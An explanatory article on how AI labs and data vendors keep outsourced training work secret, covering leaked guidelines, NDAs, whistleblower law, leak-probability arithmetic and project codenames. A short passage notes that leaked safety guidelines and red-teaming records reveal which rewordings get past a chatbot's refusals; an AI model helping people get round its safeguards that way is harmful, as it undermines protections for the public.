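# Confidentiality controls over outsourced AI training data work

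## What labs send out, why they keep it secret, and how it gets out

Confidentiality controls over outsourced AI training data work are the agreements, working rules and technical restrictions that AI companies use to try to keep secret what they pay outside workers to make. Labs, the companies that train frontier AI models (the most capable of their day), need people to write example questions and answers, grade a model's output and build tests for it. They buy much of this work from specialist firms, which recruit contractors to do it. Labs want the work kept secret because anyone who sees enough of it can tell what they are training their models to do.

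Many people see some of the material labs send out. In *AI contract workers seldom recognised but have growing importance, report says*, Combs reported an Oxford Economics estimate that the industry supports earning opportunities for nearly 200,000 people, plus 9,000 full-time jobs. Scale AI, which sells this kind of work, commissioned the estimate and has an interest in a large number, but the proportion suggests that few of these people are permanent staff.

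### From the lab to the worker

A vendor is a company that recruits and manages people to produce training or test data for labs. Well-known vendors include Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. They call the lab "the client". Many vendors recruit through a worker-facing platform, a website or brand whose name may differ from the vendor's. According to Futurism, Surge AI uses a subsidiary named DataAnnotation.Tech to hire people to train models like Anthropic's Claude. Scale AI owns Outlier. Fortune (2025) relayed accounts from contractors whom Meta found through Outlier and one other platform. The data worker, usually a contractor, writes, labels or grades the data.

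*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese version of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, describes one such worker, who asked to be called Katya for fear of retaliation. A LinkedIn advertisement from a company called Crossing Hurdles led her to Mercor, where an AI program interviewed her. The job offer required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She then joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and detailed checklists of what made an answer ideal. Managers spoke only of "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and Mercor soon canceled it. Days later she was grading conversations between a chatbot and what looked like real users, many of them in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English. She did not learn whose material she was handling on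 either project, or what it was for. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

### What passes along the chain

Project guidelines, the instructions that define a good answer or label, are often the most revealing document in a project. Some reveal products in development. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025), Business Insider saw documents that year about a "Project Omni" at the vendor Alignerr, which showed that Meta was developing chatbots that send users unsolicited follow-up messages. Other guidelines reveal detailed policy. Futurism reported that under a set of Surge AI safety guidelines uncovered by the magazine Inc., a chatbot should refuse the question "how do I break into an office building?" but may offer a general, high-level explanation of avoiding security and looking for unsecured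 entrances. From such a page, a rival would learn how someone else had settled a hard case, a journalist would get a written standard to hold the company to, and someone seeking harmful help from the model would learn which rewording to try.

Leaked guidelines can also mislead rivals about what a lab wants. Surge AI left open a spreadsheet of websites that workers should use or avoid when fine-tuning Anthropic's models. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* names Bloomberg and Harvard among the permitted sources and The New York Times and Reddit among the forbidden ones. Anthropic replied that the vendor had made the list without its involvement. If so, a rival would have learned only what Surge AI thought Anthropic wanted, which is less useful than Anthropic's own instructions.

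Prompts, the questions and tasks that workers write for a model, show which skill a lab is working on. WIRED's report *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* describes a Meta project called Chordus, which was meant to teach models to check their answers against several internet sources. A rival would learn almost nothing from one prompt from such a project, but a few thousand would show which subjects, languages and difficulty levels the lab was paying for. If prompts from a test circulate, a model may also train on them, and its score on that test would then no longer measure its ability.

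A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a model's answer. Most work can't be checked automatically, as code can by running it. There is no objective test of whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on having professionals write the criteria down, 凤凰网 reports. Rubrics are probably the most reusable material in the whole chain, because a rival could start grading its own model with them the day it got them, without paying the experts. A journalist could learn from them which professions' work the lab hopes to automate. An attacker could sell them but would gain little else.

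Workers also see what models produce. According to Contrary Research's outline of Surge AI's services, some annotators compare responses to the same question, record which is better and explain why, while others try to make a model break its safety rules (red teaming). When the lab has not released the model, workers see its abilities and faults before any customer does. A rival could use the responses to judge how far along the lab is or, with enough of them, train its own model to imitate the unreleased one. Red-teaming records would be more useful to an attacker because they list methods that worked.

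Labs also send out real users' conversations, and the users have the most to lose if these leak. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, summarize what the user wanted and rate a set of replies. They do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier requests, which in some cases includes where the person may live. OpenAI first runs the text through a filter for personal information and acknowledges that the filter misses things. According to Fortune, contractors on Meta projects told Business Insider that unredacted personal data was more common there than in similar work for other companies. An attacker could use such material for fraud or blackmail, a rival could study what people use the product for, and a journalist could learn that people read the chats at all.

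### How much the secret is worth

Labs justify secrecy mainly by pointing to competitors. Training data can show other labs, in the United States and China, key details of how a company trains its models, according to WIRED. Elon Musk's company xAI made this argument when it sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025) quotes the company's argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In a later motion, xAI warned that disclosure would hand competitors "a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. A vendor's ownership may matter for the same reason. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that OpenAI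 was withdrawing from Scale AI just after Meta, a rival, had taken a stake in it. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI worried about what Meta might see, though the timing alone does not prove it.

It is hard to say how much a rival would gain from a leak. In March 2026, the judge in xAI's case refused to suspend the law and found the company's claims too abstract. xAI had conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and had not alleged that its own were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, PPC Land (2026) reported. The judge accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, and xAI has appealed, according to IAPP. The case concerns published summaries, so it is only indirectly relevant to a leaked rubric. After intruders broke into Mercor in 2026, WIRED reported that it was unclear whether the data would meaningfully help a competitor. Surge AI dismissed the leaked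 safety guidelines as several years old and purely for internal research, but they were last updated in July 2024, which casts some doubt on that description.

Labs have a legal reason to control information even where its commercial value is doubtful. Under both California and federal law, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken steps to keep it secret. A lab that fails to protect its guidelines may lose the right to sue over them.

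People outside the labs and some of the workers object to this secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that secrecy about training data can conceal problematic practices, such as the use of unlicensed material, and makes it harder for researchers and auditors to judge a model's safety. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) observes, for example, that nobody can verify a company's account of what it paid its data workers by questioning a model. In *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison comments on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what chatbot behavior was acceptable. He found its confidentiality understandable but frustrating, because such documents are some of the best descriptions of how these systems should behave.

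Workers object that secrecy can hide what they are made to look at, and that they lose their jobs if they speak out. In February 2026, workers in Kenya employed by the vendor Sama told two Swedish newspapers that they had reviewed footage from Meta's smart glasses of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Britain's data regulator wrote to Meta, and Kenya's opened an investigation. Within two months Meta had ended the contract and Sama had announced 1,108 redundancies, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, which Sama denies. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement believes these were "standards of secrecy". Meta has not responded to that charge, but maintains that users consent to human review. Whatever the reason for the cancellation, workers at other vendors could easily conclude that speaking out is dangerous.

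### Five ways out

A leak is any escape of confidential material, whether by accident, by a worker's choice or through an intruder. A breach is a leak in which an intruder gets into a company's systems.

Some material gets out through files that anyone with the link can open. Surge AI's spreadsheet was exposed this way, and so were instructions for Google, Meta and xAI projects that Scale AI kept in public Google Docs, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. These leaks can be accidental, and the vendor may not notice until a reporter calls.

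Workers also talk or post online about their projects. Some do so out of conscience, like the Sama workers, and others perhaps only to complain about pay or to ask other contractors for help with a confusing task. A worker may also paste a prompt or a page of guidelines into an outside tool, typically another company's chatbot, to finish the task faster. The text then sits on the servers of a company that may be a rival lab. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that blocking copy and paste and forbidding such tools reduce this but don't end it. Vendors may not find out, either. In a study of freelancers, *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 39% disclosed their use of AI only if the client asked, and 12% volunteered it. Neither paper measured leaks from labs' projects, so any estimate of how much leaks this way is a guess.

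Access kept after a project ends is the easiest route to forget. Projects can start and stop within days, as Katya's did, and each one leaves behind accounts, shared folders and chat channels that somebody has to close. The last route is a break-in at the vendor, where an intruder can take everything at once without any worker's help.

Labs and vendors use fairly standard controls against leaks. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which the signer promises not to reveal specified information. A codename hides a project's client and purpose. Compartmentalization divides work and information so that each person sees only what their own part requires. A virtual desktop runs on a remote server and sends the worker only a picture of the screen, so files need not reach the worker's own machine. A dedicated pool is a group of workers who serve one client and work separately from the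 vendor's other projects. To check the vendor's own systems, a lab can ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant judges the company's security controls against a US professional standard, or an ISO 27001 certificate, which confirms that the company's information security management system meets an international standard.

| Route | Controls meant to stop it | Controls meant to limit the damage |
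|---|---|---|
| A file open to anyone with the link | Access by named account; regular checks of sharing settings | Codenames; splitting guidelines by task |
| A worker who talks or posts | NDAs; screening; dedicated pools | Codenames; compartmentalization |
| A worker who pastes material into an outside tool | Virtual desktops with copying blocked; monitoring | Compartmentalization |
| Access kept after a project ends | Expiry dates on access; prompt closing of accounts | Virtual desktops, which leave no local copies |
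| An intruder at the vendor | Security requirements in the contract; audits, SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates | Separate storage for each client; deletion of old data; a breach plan |

### The arithmetic of exposure

Suppose that each of n people leaks with probability p over the life of a project, independently of the others. One person keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, and all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is

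1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 people and 63% with 1,000. Making each of the 1,000 people ten times less likely to leak cuts the 63% to roughly 10%, and so does letting only 100 of them see the material. NDAs and screening are meant to reduce each person's chance of leaking, while compartmentalization reduces the number of people who know anything worth leaking.

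The 0.1% is only illustrative. Grimes (2016), a physicist, used the same formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to estimate how long large conspiracies could stay hidden. Grimes estimated p from three secrets that did come out, including the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, and got between about 4 in a million and 2.5 in 10,000 per person per year. For 1,000 people over one year, those rates give a 0.4% to 22% chance of a leak. Grimes chose assumptions favorable to secrecy, and the people keeping these secrets were mostly government staff, not contractors whom a vendor might drop after two days. The rate for data work could well be higher, but nobody has published one. Grimes also concluded that secrets last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet, which probably holds for data work too.

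The formula's weak assumption is that workers leak independently. They share a Slack channel, a pay rate and sometimes a grievance, so a canceled project or a disturbing batch of footage can push many of them toward talking at once. For the same average p, this clustering makes the chance of at least one leak lower than the formula gives, but it makes the bad case worse because several people leak together. The formula hardly applies to an open link or an intruder. Cutting a team from 1,000 people to 50 does little to stop someone who has the vendor's passwords. Where competing labs share a vendor, a single breach can expose the secrets of all of them, as The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) points out.

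## Non-disclosure agreements: what they forbid, what the law allows, and whether workers keep them

Data workers usually sign an NDA before they see any project material, so it is the first confidentiality control most of them meet. Vendors ask everyone to sign one, probably because each extra signature costs them almost nothing.

### What workers sign

A worker's promise of confidentiality is often one part of a longer contract. At the vendor iMerit, a new worker signs a master services agreement and company policies, then a statement of work for each project, according to iMerit's *Agreements*. At Mercor, the worker first signs an offer letter, then terms of work, a tax form and a Confidential Information and Inventions Assignment Agreement, which Mercor describes as protecting the client's intellectual property and data. Workers can read all of these documents before signing and can refuse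 to sign, but they can't negotiate changes because Mercor uses the same text for every contractor.

The *Annotator Master Services Agreement* of Claru AI, a trade name of the AI company Reka AI, shows how such promises read in full. The contract runs to roughly 7,000 words and binds workers when they click "I Accept" or first use the platform, whichever comes sooner, although one clause states that the parties negotiated it. Some passages have the same wording as passages in the *Annotator Master Services Agreement* of Moonvalley, another AI company, so the two contracts probably started from a shared template.

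Claru AI first defines confidential information as material that a reasonable person would recognize as confidential. Three paragraphs later, the worker agrees that everything on the platform is confidential, including project details, guidelines, training materials, other workers' answers and the platform's features. The usual exceptions cover information that is public, that the worker already knew or developed independently, or that came lawfully from someone else.

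The worker also promises not to use anything learned on the platform to write similar guidelines or to advise others on good data labeling. This restricts the use of skills as much as documents, since someone who has spent a year writing rubrics for Claru AI could hardly write one for another company without drawing on that experience. Claru AI allows its workers to label data for others, but only if they keep this promise.

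HumanSignal, which runs an annotation platform, defines confidential information as the materials it or its customers supply, whatever users submit, and everything the worker produces. It also addresses one of the leak routes described earlier by barring workers from putting task content into any outside AI system without written consent.

Claru AI's contract forbids workers from trying to find out who the client is or where the data came from, and it allows the client to enforce those terms against them directly. A worker could therefore face a claim from a company they were not allowed to try to identify.

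The duty of confidentiality at Claru AI lasts for five years after the agreement ends, while HumanSignal's confidentiality section has no end date. Five years is a long time for a contractor whose project lasted two days, and the guidelines may be out of date much sooner. Surge AI played down its own leaked guidelines partly by saying they were old. But an end date is risky for the lab, because some US courts have taken an expired duty of confidentiality as a sign that the owner had stopped protecting the secret. Many lawyers therefore make the duty last as long as the information remains a trade secret.

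Assignment of inventions protects confidentiality because a contractor who writes a prompt might otherwise own the copyright in it and could sell it to a rival lab. Claru AI's workers assign all annotations, notes, ideas and inventions connected with the work from the moment they create them. They keep what they made beforehand, but if they build any of it into a deliverable, Claru AI gets a permanent, free license to use it and pass it on. This would apply, for example, to a doctor who adapted cases from a private teaching collection.

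Claru AI's penalties for a breach of confidentiality are heavy on paper. The company can end the agreement at once, and if it does so for a material breach, it owes the worker nothing more, not even unpaid fees. It can also ask a court for an order to stop a leak. The worker must cover Claru AI's losses and legal costs when a third party sues over the worker's breach, or over "any unauthorized access to Work Product". Read literally, that phrase would make a worker pay for a break-in that was entirely the platform's fault. The agreement limits Claru AI's liability to the fees it paid the worker for the project in question but does not limit the worker's liability.

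Workers are more likely to face the penalties in Mercor's *Account Security and Conduct*: Mercor may cut or reverse pay for the affected work, then remove the worker from the project, then suspend the account. In an older set of terms, still online in September 2025, Mercor threatened legal action against workers who worked, paid or unpaid, for any client it had introduced them to within two years after leaving, unless Mercor agreed in writing. A worker whose managers spoke only of "the client" would have had trouble knowing which company to avoid. California voids most contracts that stop people from practicing their trade, so this term may not have been enforceable there.

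### What a worker may post

Mercor's *Social Media and Internet Use Policies* has two short lists of what workers may and may not do, so they can check whether they can mention a project on LinkedIn without reading 7,000 words of contract. Workers may call themselves Mercor contractors, describe their onboarding, summarize their work in general terms and review Mercor on sites such as Glassdoor. For example, a worker may say that they wrote coding problems that models could not solve and documented the correct solutions. Workers may not name a client, post screenshots or completed tasks, pass on questions that others on the project have asked, or reuse the work elsewhere.

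This seems a sensible limit. A rival that collected thousands of such profiles could learn which skills Mercor was hiring for, but it could learn most of that from Mercor's job advertisements. It would not learn which lab was paying or what the guidelines contained. The worker still has something to put on a résumé. Because the policy allows reviews of Mercor, a contractor can also complain in public about late payment or a bad manager without breaking it.

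Even short rules can confuse people. Mercor has also published a version of its rules that told workers to give the company's name as "Mercor Intelligence", not "Mercor". A contractor who had saved one version could break the other without knowing. iMerit has a simpler rule that consultants should post nothing about their iMerit work on social media. This is easier to remember and enforce, but it prevents workers from showing their experience there, and some will probably ignore it.

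### Why labs want signatures from people they may never sue

The federal definition of a trade secret, 18 U.S.C. 1839(3), requires that the owner take "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret and that the information have value because others don't know it. If a lab's guidelines reached a competitor and the lab sued, the competitor's lawyers would ask how many contractors had seen them and what those contractors had promised. Without a signed promise from each contractor, the lab might lose for failing to take reasonable measures, regardless of the guidelines' value.

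A signed NDA also gives the lab a claim against whoever received the material, who is far more likely to have money than the worker who disclosed it. Under the same statute, a person misappropriates a secret by disclosing it in breach of a duty to keep it, and a company does so by acquiring it when it knows, or should know, that somebody broke such a duty. The NDA creates that duty, so the lab can bring claims against both the worker and the recipient.

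In September 2025 Scale AI sued its rival Mercor and a former Scale AI manager, Eugene Ling. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) reports that Scale AI alleged Ling had copied more than 100 documents, including customer strategy documents, to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor. Ling managed client relationships and was not a data worker. It is unclear whether any lab or vendor has ever sued a data worker over a leak. A company would gain little from such a suit, because the defendant could not pay much, might live in another country, and might attract sympathetic press coverage, and the case would draw more attention to the leaked material.

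An NDA can be worth having even if nobody ever enforces it against a worker, but on its own it is weak evidence that a lab took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. A lab that collected 10,000 signatures but left its guidelines in a document open to anyone with the link, as Scale AI did with clients' instructions, would have trouble convincing a court that it had taken such measures.

### What the law lets workers say anyway

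The broadest US protection for people who know trade secrets is 18 U.S.C. 1833(b). It protects anyone from civil and criminal liability under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in court filings made under seal. The statute counts contractors as employees. Employers must tell workers about the immunity, either in the contract or in a policy that the contract cites. If an employer fails to do so, the worker keeps the immunity, and the employer cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from that worker under the federal statute.

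HumanSignal's agreement includes the notice and adds two permissions that the statute does not require. Workers may communicate with any government agency and give it documents without telling HumanSignal, and they may share information about pay. The first permission matters because the federal immunity covers liability under trade secret law and does not mention ordinary breach-of-contract claims. Claru AI's agreement has no such notice and no general permission to contact agencies. It allows disclosure when the law compels it, but the worker must first notify the company in writing. A court might well refuse to punish a worker for reporting a crime, whatever the contract said, but the worker would not learn that from reading the agreement.

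None of this protects a worker who goes to a journalist. Other US laws help in particular cases. The Speak Out Act of 2022 prevents courts from enforcing an NDA in a sexual harassment or assault dispute if the worker signed it before the dispute arose. The act may do little for workers who object to labeling disturbing sexual images, because that work is not obviously harassment in the legal sense. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting possible securities violations to the commission.

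Whether an NDA can stop workers from complaining about pay and conditions depends largely on whether they are employees. The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over their working conditions, which includes comparing wages and talking to the press about conditions. An NDA that takes this right away may be unlawful. The act excludes independent contractors, so a contractor may lack these rights even when doing the same work under the same NDA as an employee. Mercor engages everyone on its platform as an independent contractor.

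At least in the United States, the exclusion seems to affect only a minority of data workers. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025 and found that only about a fifth were independent contractors. The survey spread through social media and workers' networks, so it may have missed the short-term experts whom firms like Mercor recruit.

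A company also cannot make someone a contractor just by saying so in a contract. HumanSignal's terms have workers agree that the company does not control their work, that the tasks lie outside its usual business, and that they run an independent trade of the same kind. These terms repeat California's three-part test for contractor status almost word for word, but a court would look at what happens in practice. Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that it had misclassified workers in California, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, an account by the law firm King & Siegel. A settlement does not decide whether workers were misclassified, so contractors at other vendors still cannot be sure which rights they have.

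US whistleblower law written for AI mostly does not cover data workers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks and from making contracts that prevent such reports. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it does not cover a contractor who grades chatbot answers for a vendor. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover independent contractors too, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

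European law protects a wider range of people who speak out. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers the self-employed and anyone working under a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, and no contract can remove its protection. It applies to breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as data protection and product safety, and the AI Act adds breaches of its own rules. It mostly doesn't cover complaints about pay and hours. A contractor in Dublin who thought a lab was showing reviewers personal data unlawfully could safely take the evidence to the data protection authority. Giving it to a reporter would usually be safe only if an earlier report had led to no proper action, or if there was an urgent danger to the public or good reason to distrust the authorities. It is doubtful whether the directive applies to a labeler in Nairobi working for an American vendor.

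### Whether workers keep their promise

For the "Project Lily" story, Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and real ChatGPT users' prompts despite confidentiality rules, and spoke to someone who works with those prompts. Whoever supplied the material had very probably signed a non-disclosure agreement, since these are standard. The guides told reviewers to escalate tasks containing personal information, so workers had an approved way to raise a concern about a particular conversation, but the public would still not have known that the reviews were happening. The person Cox interviewed thought ChatGPT's users would not imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations.

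To protect sources, Cox quoted none of the prompts, which suggests that a quoted prompt could expose a leaker. A lab that recognized a quoted conversation could look up which contractors had opened it and end their contracts without going to court. The NDA would provide the grounds, but a worker's fear would depend mostly on the chance of getting caught.

Workers also leak for much less serious reasons. In December 2022 Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review on 15 images that test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner had taken inside people's homes in 2020. One showed a woman on the toilet. iRobot had sent the images to Scale AI for labeling, and gig workers in Venezuela had posted them in Facebook and Discord groups where they talked about their work. The testers had agreed to let iRobot collect video, but not to let workers post images from it online. iRobot said that the posts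 broke a written non-disclosure agreement with its labeling vendor, and that it would stop working with the vendor. By then strangers had already shared the images, and enforcing the agreement could not undo that. Keeping the images confidential would have protected the people in them at least as much as the company.

Neither leak shows that NDAs don't work, because the leaks they prevent go unseen. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 500 people work on a project and that an NDA halves each person's chance of leaking, from 0.2% to 0.1%. By the formula given earlier, the chance of at least one leak falls from 63% to 39%. The NDA would help, but projects of this size would still leak quite often. Measuring the real effect would require comparing leaks among similar workers with and without an NDA, and vendors have little reason to hire anyone without one.

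There is better evidence that NDAs stop people from complaining under their own names. Rojas, in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, interviewed Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five labeling platforms. Fuentes said that one employer had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work, but she could not name the company because of an NDA. The name of a company that owes wages is not much of a trade secret, and it would be useful to anyone thinking of working there.

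Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee (2025) report in *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* that researchers from Equidem, a labor rights organization, approached hundreds of data labelers and content moderators (workers who review social media posts for banned material) in four countries. In Colombia, 75 of the 105 people they approached (71%) declined to speak, as did 68 of 110 (62%) in Kenya. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) is based on interviews with the 113 workers across the four countries who agreed. The fieldwork ran from August to October 2024, according to a summary of Equidem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*.

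Local organizers and union leaders, who are well placed to know, blamed NDAs when the researchers asked why so many workers had refused. Ephantus Kanyugi of Kenya's Data Labelers Association said workers came to the group "shaking, terrified by what they've signed". But the explanation did not come from the workers who refused, and both the organizers and Equidem campaign for better conditions.

Workers may have refused interviews for reasons other than NDAs. People also refuse because they are busy, distrust strangers or do not want to revisit horrible images. They may also fear losing their jobs, with or without an NDA. Rojas reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor on Google's AI, dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025 after several had complained about pay and conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Most of the American workers quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity stayed anonymous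 to avoid retaliation, which workers without NDAs could also have done.

The figures can't separate these causes because they include no similar workers without NDAs for comparison. A better test would need a vendor to give a random half of its workers a signed letter permitting interviews about working conditions. Researchers could then invite both halves to interviews. If, for example, 65% refused without the letter and 40% with it, the NDA would explain a good part of the refusals. If the two rates were similar, fear of losing work would be the better explanation, though some workers might not trust the letter.

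This evidence suggests that NDAs do more to deter identifiable people from speaking than to deter anonymous people from leaking. If so, NDAs give labs less secrecy, and burden workers more, than labs suppose.

### Silence about conditions, and a narrower agreement

Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee argue that NDAs are meant to silence workers. They say the agreements keep workers from talking even to relatives and therapists, discourage unions, and let tech companies claim ignorance of abuses further down the supply chain. Onyango, a Kenyan who did labeling work for Meta and OpenAI, told Equidem about being unable to share anything with family. In its interviews, Equidem documented more than 60 cases of serious psychological harm, including depression and post-traumatic stress disorder.

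The wording of some contracts supports part of the charge. Claru AI allows workers to discuss confidential information in confidence with lawyers, accountants and banks, but not with doctors, therapists or family members. Since everything on the platform is confidential, a labeler who described an upsetting image to a therapist would breach the contract. Workers also may not identify Claru AI in an interview without its written approval. During the contract and for a year afterwards, they may not encourage other workers to reduce or stop their work for the company, which on its face would cover calling for a strike. A court might refuse to enforce some of these terms, but few people on gig wages can afford a court case.

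Intent is harder to show. If the contract is a template, nobody at the company may have thought about therapists. Labs also have an honest reason to prefer broad wording, since workers cannot always tell what is sensitive. A contractor who complains online about the workload of writing 200 chemistry problems in Malay in a week also reveals to rivals what some lab is trying to teach its model. If everything is secret, the worker doesn't have to judge what is sensitive and the vendor doesn't have to explain it.

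But broad wording has drawbacks for the lab too. If the contract makes every menu on the platform confidential, workers can't tell from it that the rubrics matter and the menus do not. Courts may also refuse to enforce broad terms. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they effectively kept a former employee from working in his field. Claru AI's contract is under California law, and its ban on advising others about data labeling looks open to the same objection.

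Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee want NDAs limited to proprietary data. Mercor's social media policy and HumanSignal's permissions already go some way towards that. A narrow agreement that built on them could read roughly like this:

1. You will keep secret the project guidelines, rubrics, prompts, model answers and users' data that we show you, and the client's name if you learn it.
2. You may tell anyone about your pay, hours, workload and treatment, and you may name us. You may say in general terms what kind of work you did and whether the material was disturbing.
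3. You may tell a doctor, therapist, lawyer or union representative whatever they need in order to help you, provided that they keep it confidential. You may not give them copies of users' data, except where a lawyer needs them for a legal claim.
4. You may report a suspected violation of law to any public authority, with documents, and without telling us. (The federal immunity notice follows here.)
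5. Your duty ends two years after the project. For trade secrets it lasts as long as they remain secret, and for users' personal data it does not end.
6. If you break this agreement we may remove you from the project and claim for losses that you caused deliberately or through serious carelessness. We will still pay you for work we have accepted.
7. If you are unsure whether you may share something, ask the person named here, who will reply within two working days.

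A lab would give up little that it could defend in court. It would still have a signed duty covering everything a competitor could use, and a clearer list to put before a judge. The main drawback is that some workers would misjudge what counts as general terms, as in the case of the Malay chemistry problems, though examples like Mercor's would help. A large vendor could test whether the narrow version leads to more leaks by giving it to 15,000 workers and the usual version to another 15,000. If 0.1% of people leaked under the usual terms, the vendor would expect about 15 leaks in that group. Twice as many in the narrow group would be fairly good evidence that the narrow version was worse, so long as the vendor was equally likely to hear about leaks in both groups.

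The hardest question is whether workers may name the client. Under this draft, the Sama workers who reviewed footage from Meta's smart glasses could have reported everything to a data regulator, with documents. They could also have told a newspaper that their employer made them watch strangers undress, but not that the footage came from Meta's glasses, which is why the story mattered to people who owned a pair. An exception for serious harm to the public, like the one in the EU directive, could be added, but each worker would then have to judge what was serious, and a lab would have to accept that some would judge differently.

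## Codenames and hidden clients

An NDA deters only workers who fear the consequences of breaking it. Hiding the client's name can also keep workers who would willingly break the NDA from revealing it, because they don't know who the client is.

### What workers see instead of a name

The codename is often the first thing a worker learns about a project. Dzieza (2023), in *AI Is a Lot of Work*, reported on labelers in Nairobi whose projects had names like Crab Generation, Whale Segment, Woodland Gyro and Pillbox Bratwurst. These are good codenames because nobody could infer the task from them.

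Some codenames hint at a project's purpose. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, Dias (2026) describes a project called "Spoofy Doo" at the vendor Telus, which paid people in Egypt $50 to record videos imitating security camera footage. A reader might guess from the name alone that the client was interested in spoofing, which means fooling a recognition system with fakes.

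Numbered team names can reveal the size of a project. *You Could Be Next* (2026), the English original of Dzieza's feature about Katya, mentions a Mercor team called Management Consulting World No. 133. If a vendor numbers its teams from 1 and someone sees k of the numbers at random, the highest being m, the standard estimate of the total is m + m/k − 1. A single sighting of 133 gives a very rough estimate of 265 teams. Five sightings with the same maximum would give a much more reliable estimate of about 159.

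*You Could Be Next* describes it as standard practice for managers to speak only of "the client", as Katya's did, and adds that workers who find out who the client is are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. Whoever prepares the guidelines is supposed to remove brand and product names. Workers who grade a model see it under a neutral label or with no name.

A separate worker-facing platform also hides the vendor. A vendor's large customers are often public knowledge, so a worker who knows the vendor can narrow down the likely clients. Most of the annotators Dzieza met did not know that Remotasks, the site they worked on, belonged to Scale AI, and neither company mentioned the other on its website. Three months later, Scale AI acknowledged the link in *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) and said it had set up Remotasks separately to protect customers' confidentiality.

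Surge AI stayed secretive for longer. Dzieza traced three plain-looking recruitment sites, DataAnnotation, Taskup and Gethybrid, to what appeared to be Surge AI. Its chief executive, Edwin Chen, would neither confirm nor deny the connection and attributed the secrecy to clients' demands. By 2026, *You Could Be Next* was describing DataAnnotation as Surge AI's platform without qualification. A lawsuit over contractor status had also named Meta and OpenAI as Surge AI's clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025).

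Some vendors now advertise the owners and clients they used to hide. Outlier tells recruits that it is "powered by Scale AI" and that its contributors train AI for OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Secrecy may have been putting potential recruits off. Katya thought Mercor was a scam when she first saw it and closed the tab, and one of the pages where Outlier names its owner is for people who wonder whether Outlier is a scam.

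A worker who looks can often learn which vendor runs a platform and which companies buy from it, but finding out which of those companies ordered a particular project is harder. Dias reports that the Dutch research group SOMO has linked at least 30 data work platforms to five large technology companies, and that Google is among Telus's biggest clients. Even so, Dias could not find out who had ordered Spoofy Doo.

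The client may know much more about the worker than the worker knows about the client. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to give customers a worker's name, location, education and work history, but does not name those customers.

### How workers identify the client anyway

The task itself can reveal the client, even when the project has a codename. Mercor had about 5,000 people tagging videos from Instagram Reels for Meta, and anyone who recognized Instagram could guess the client. When Mercor ended that project and invited the workers to a new one called Nova, they found that it was the same job at 24% less pay, so the new codename did not hide the client from them.

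The wording of instructions can also identify a client. Victor, a Remotasks worker in Nairobi, had followed instructions almost identical to OpenAI's, so Dzieza concluded that he had probably been training ChatGPT. Other workers found a brand or a chatbot's name that somebody had forgotten to remove. In 2025, reporters found Scale AI files open to the public, including a presentation with Google's logo on it.

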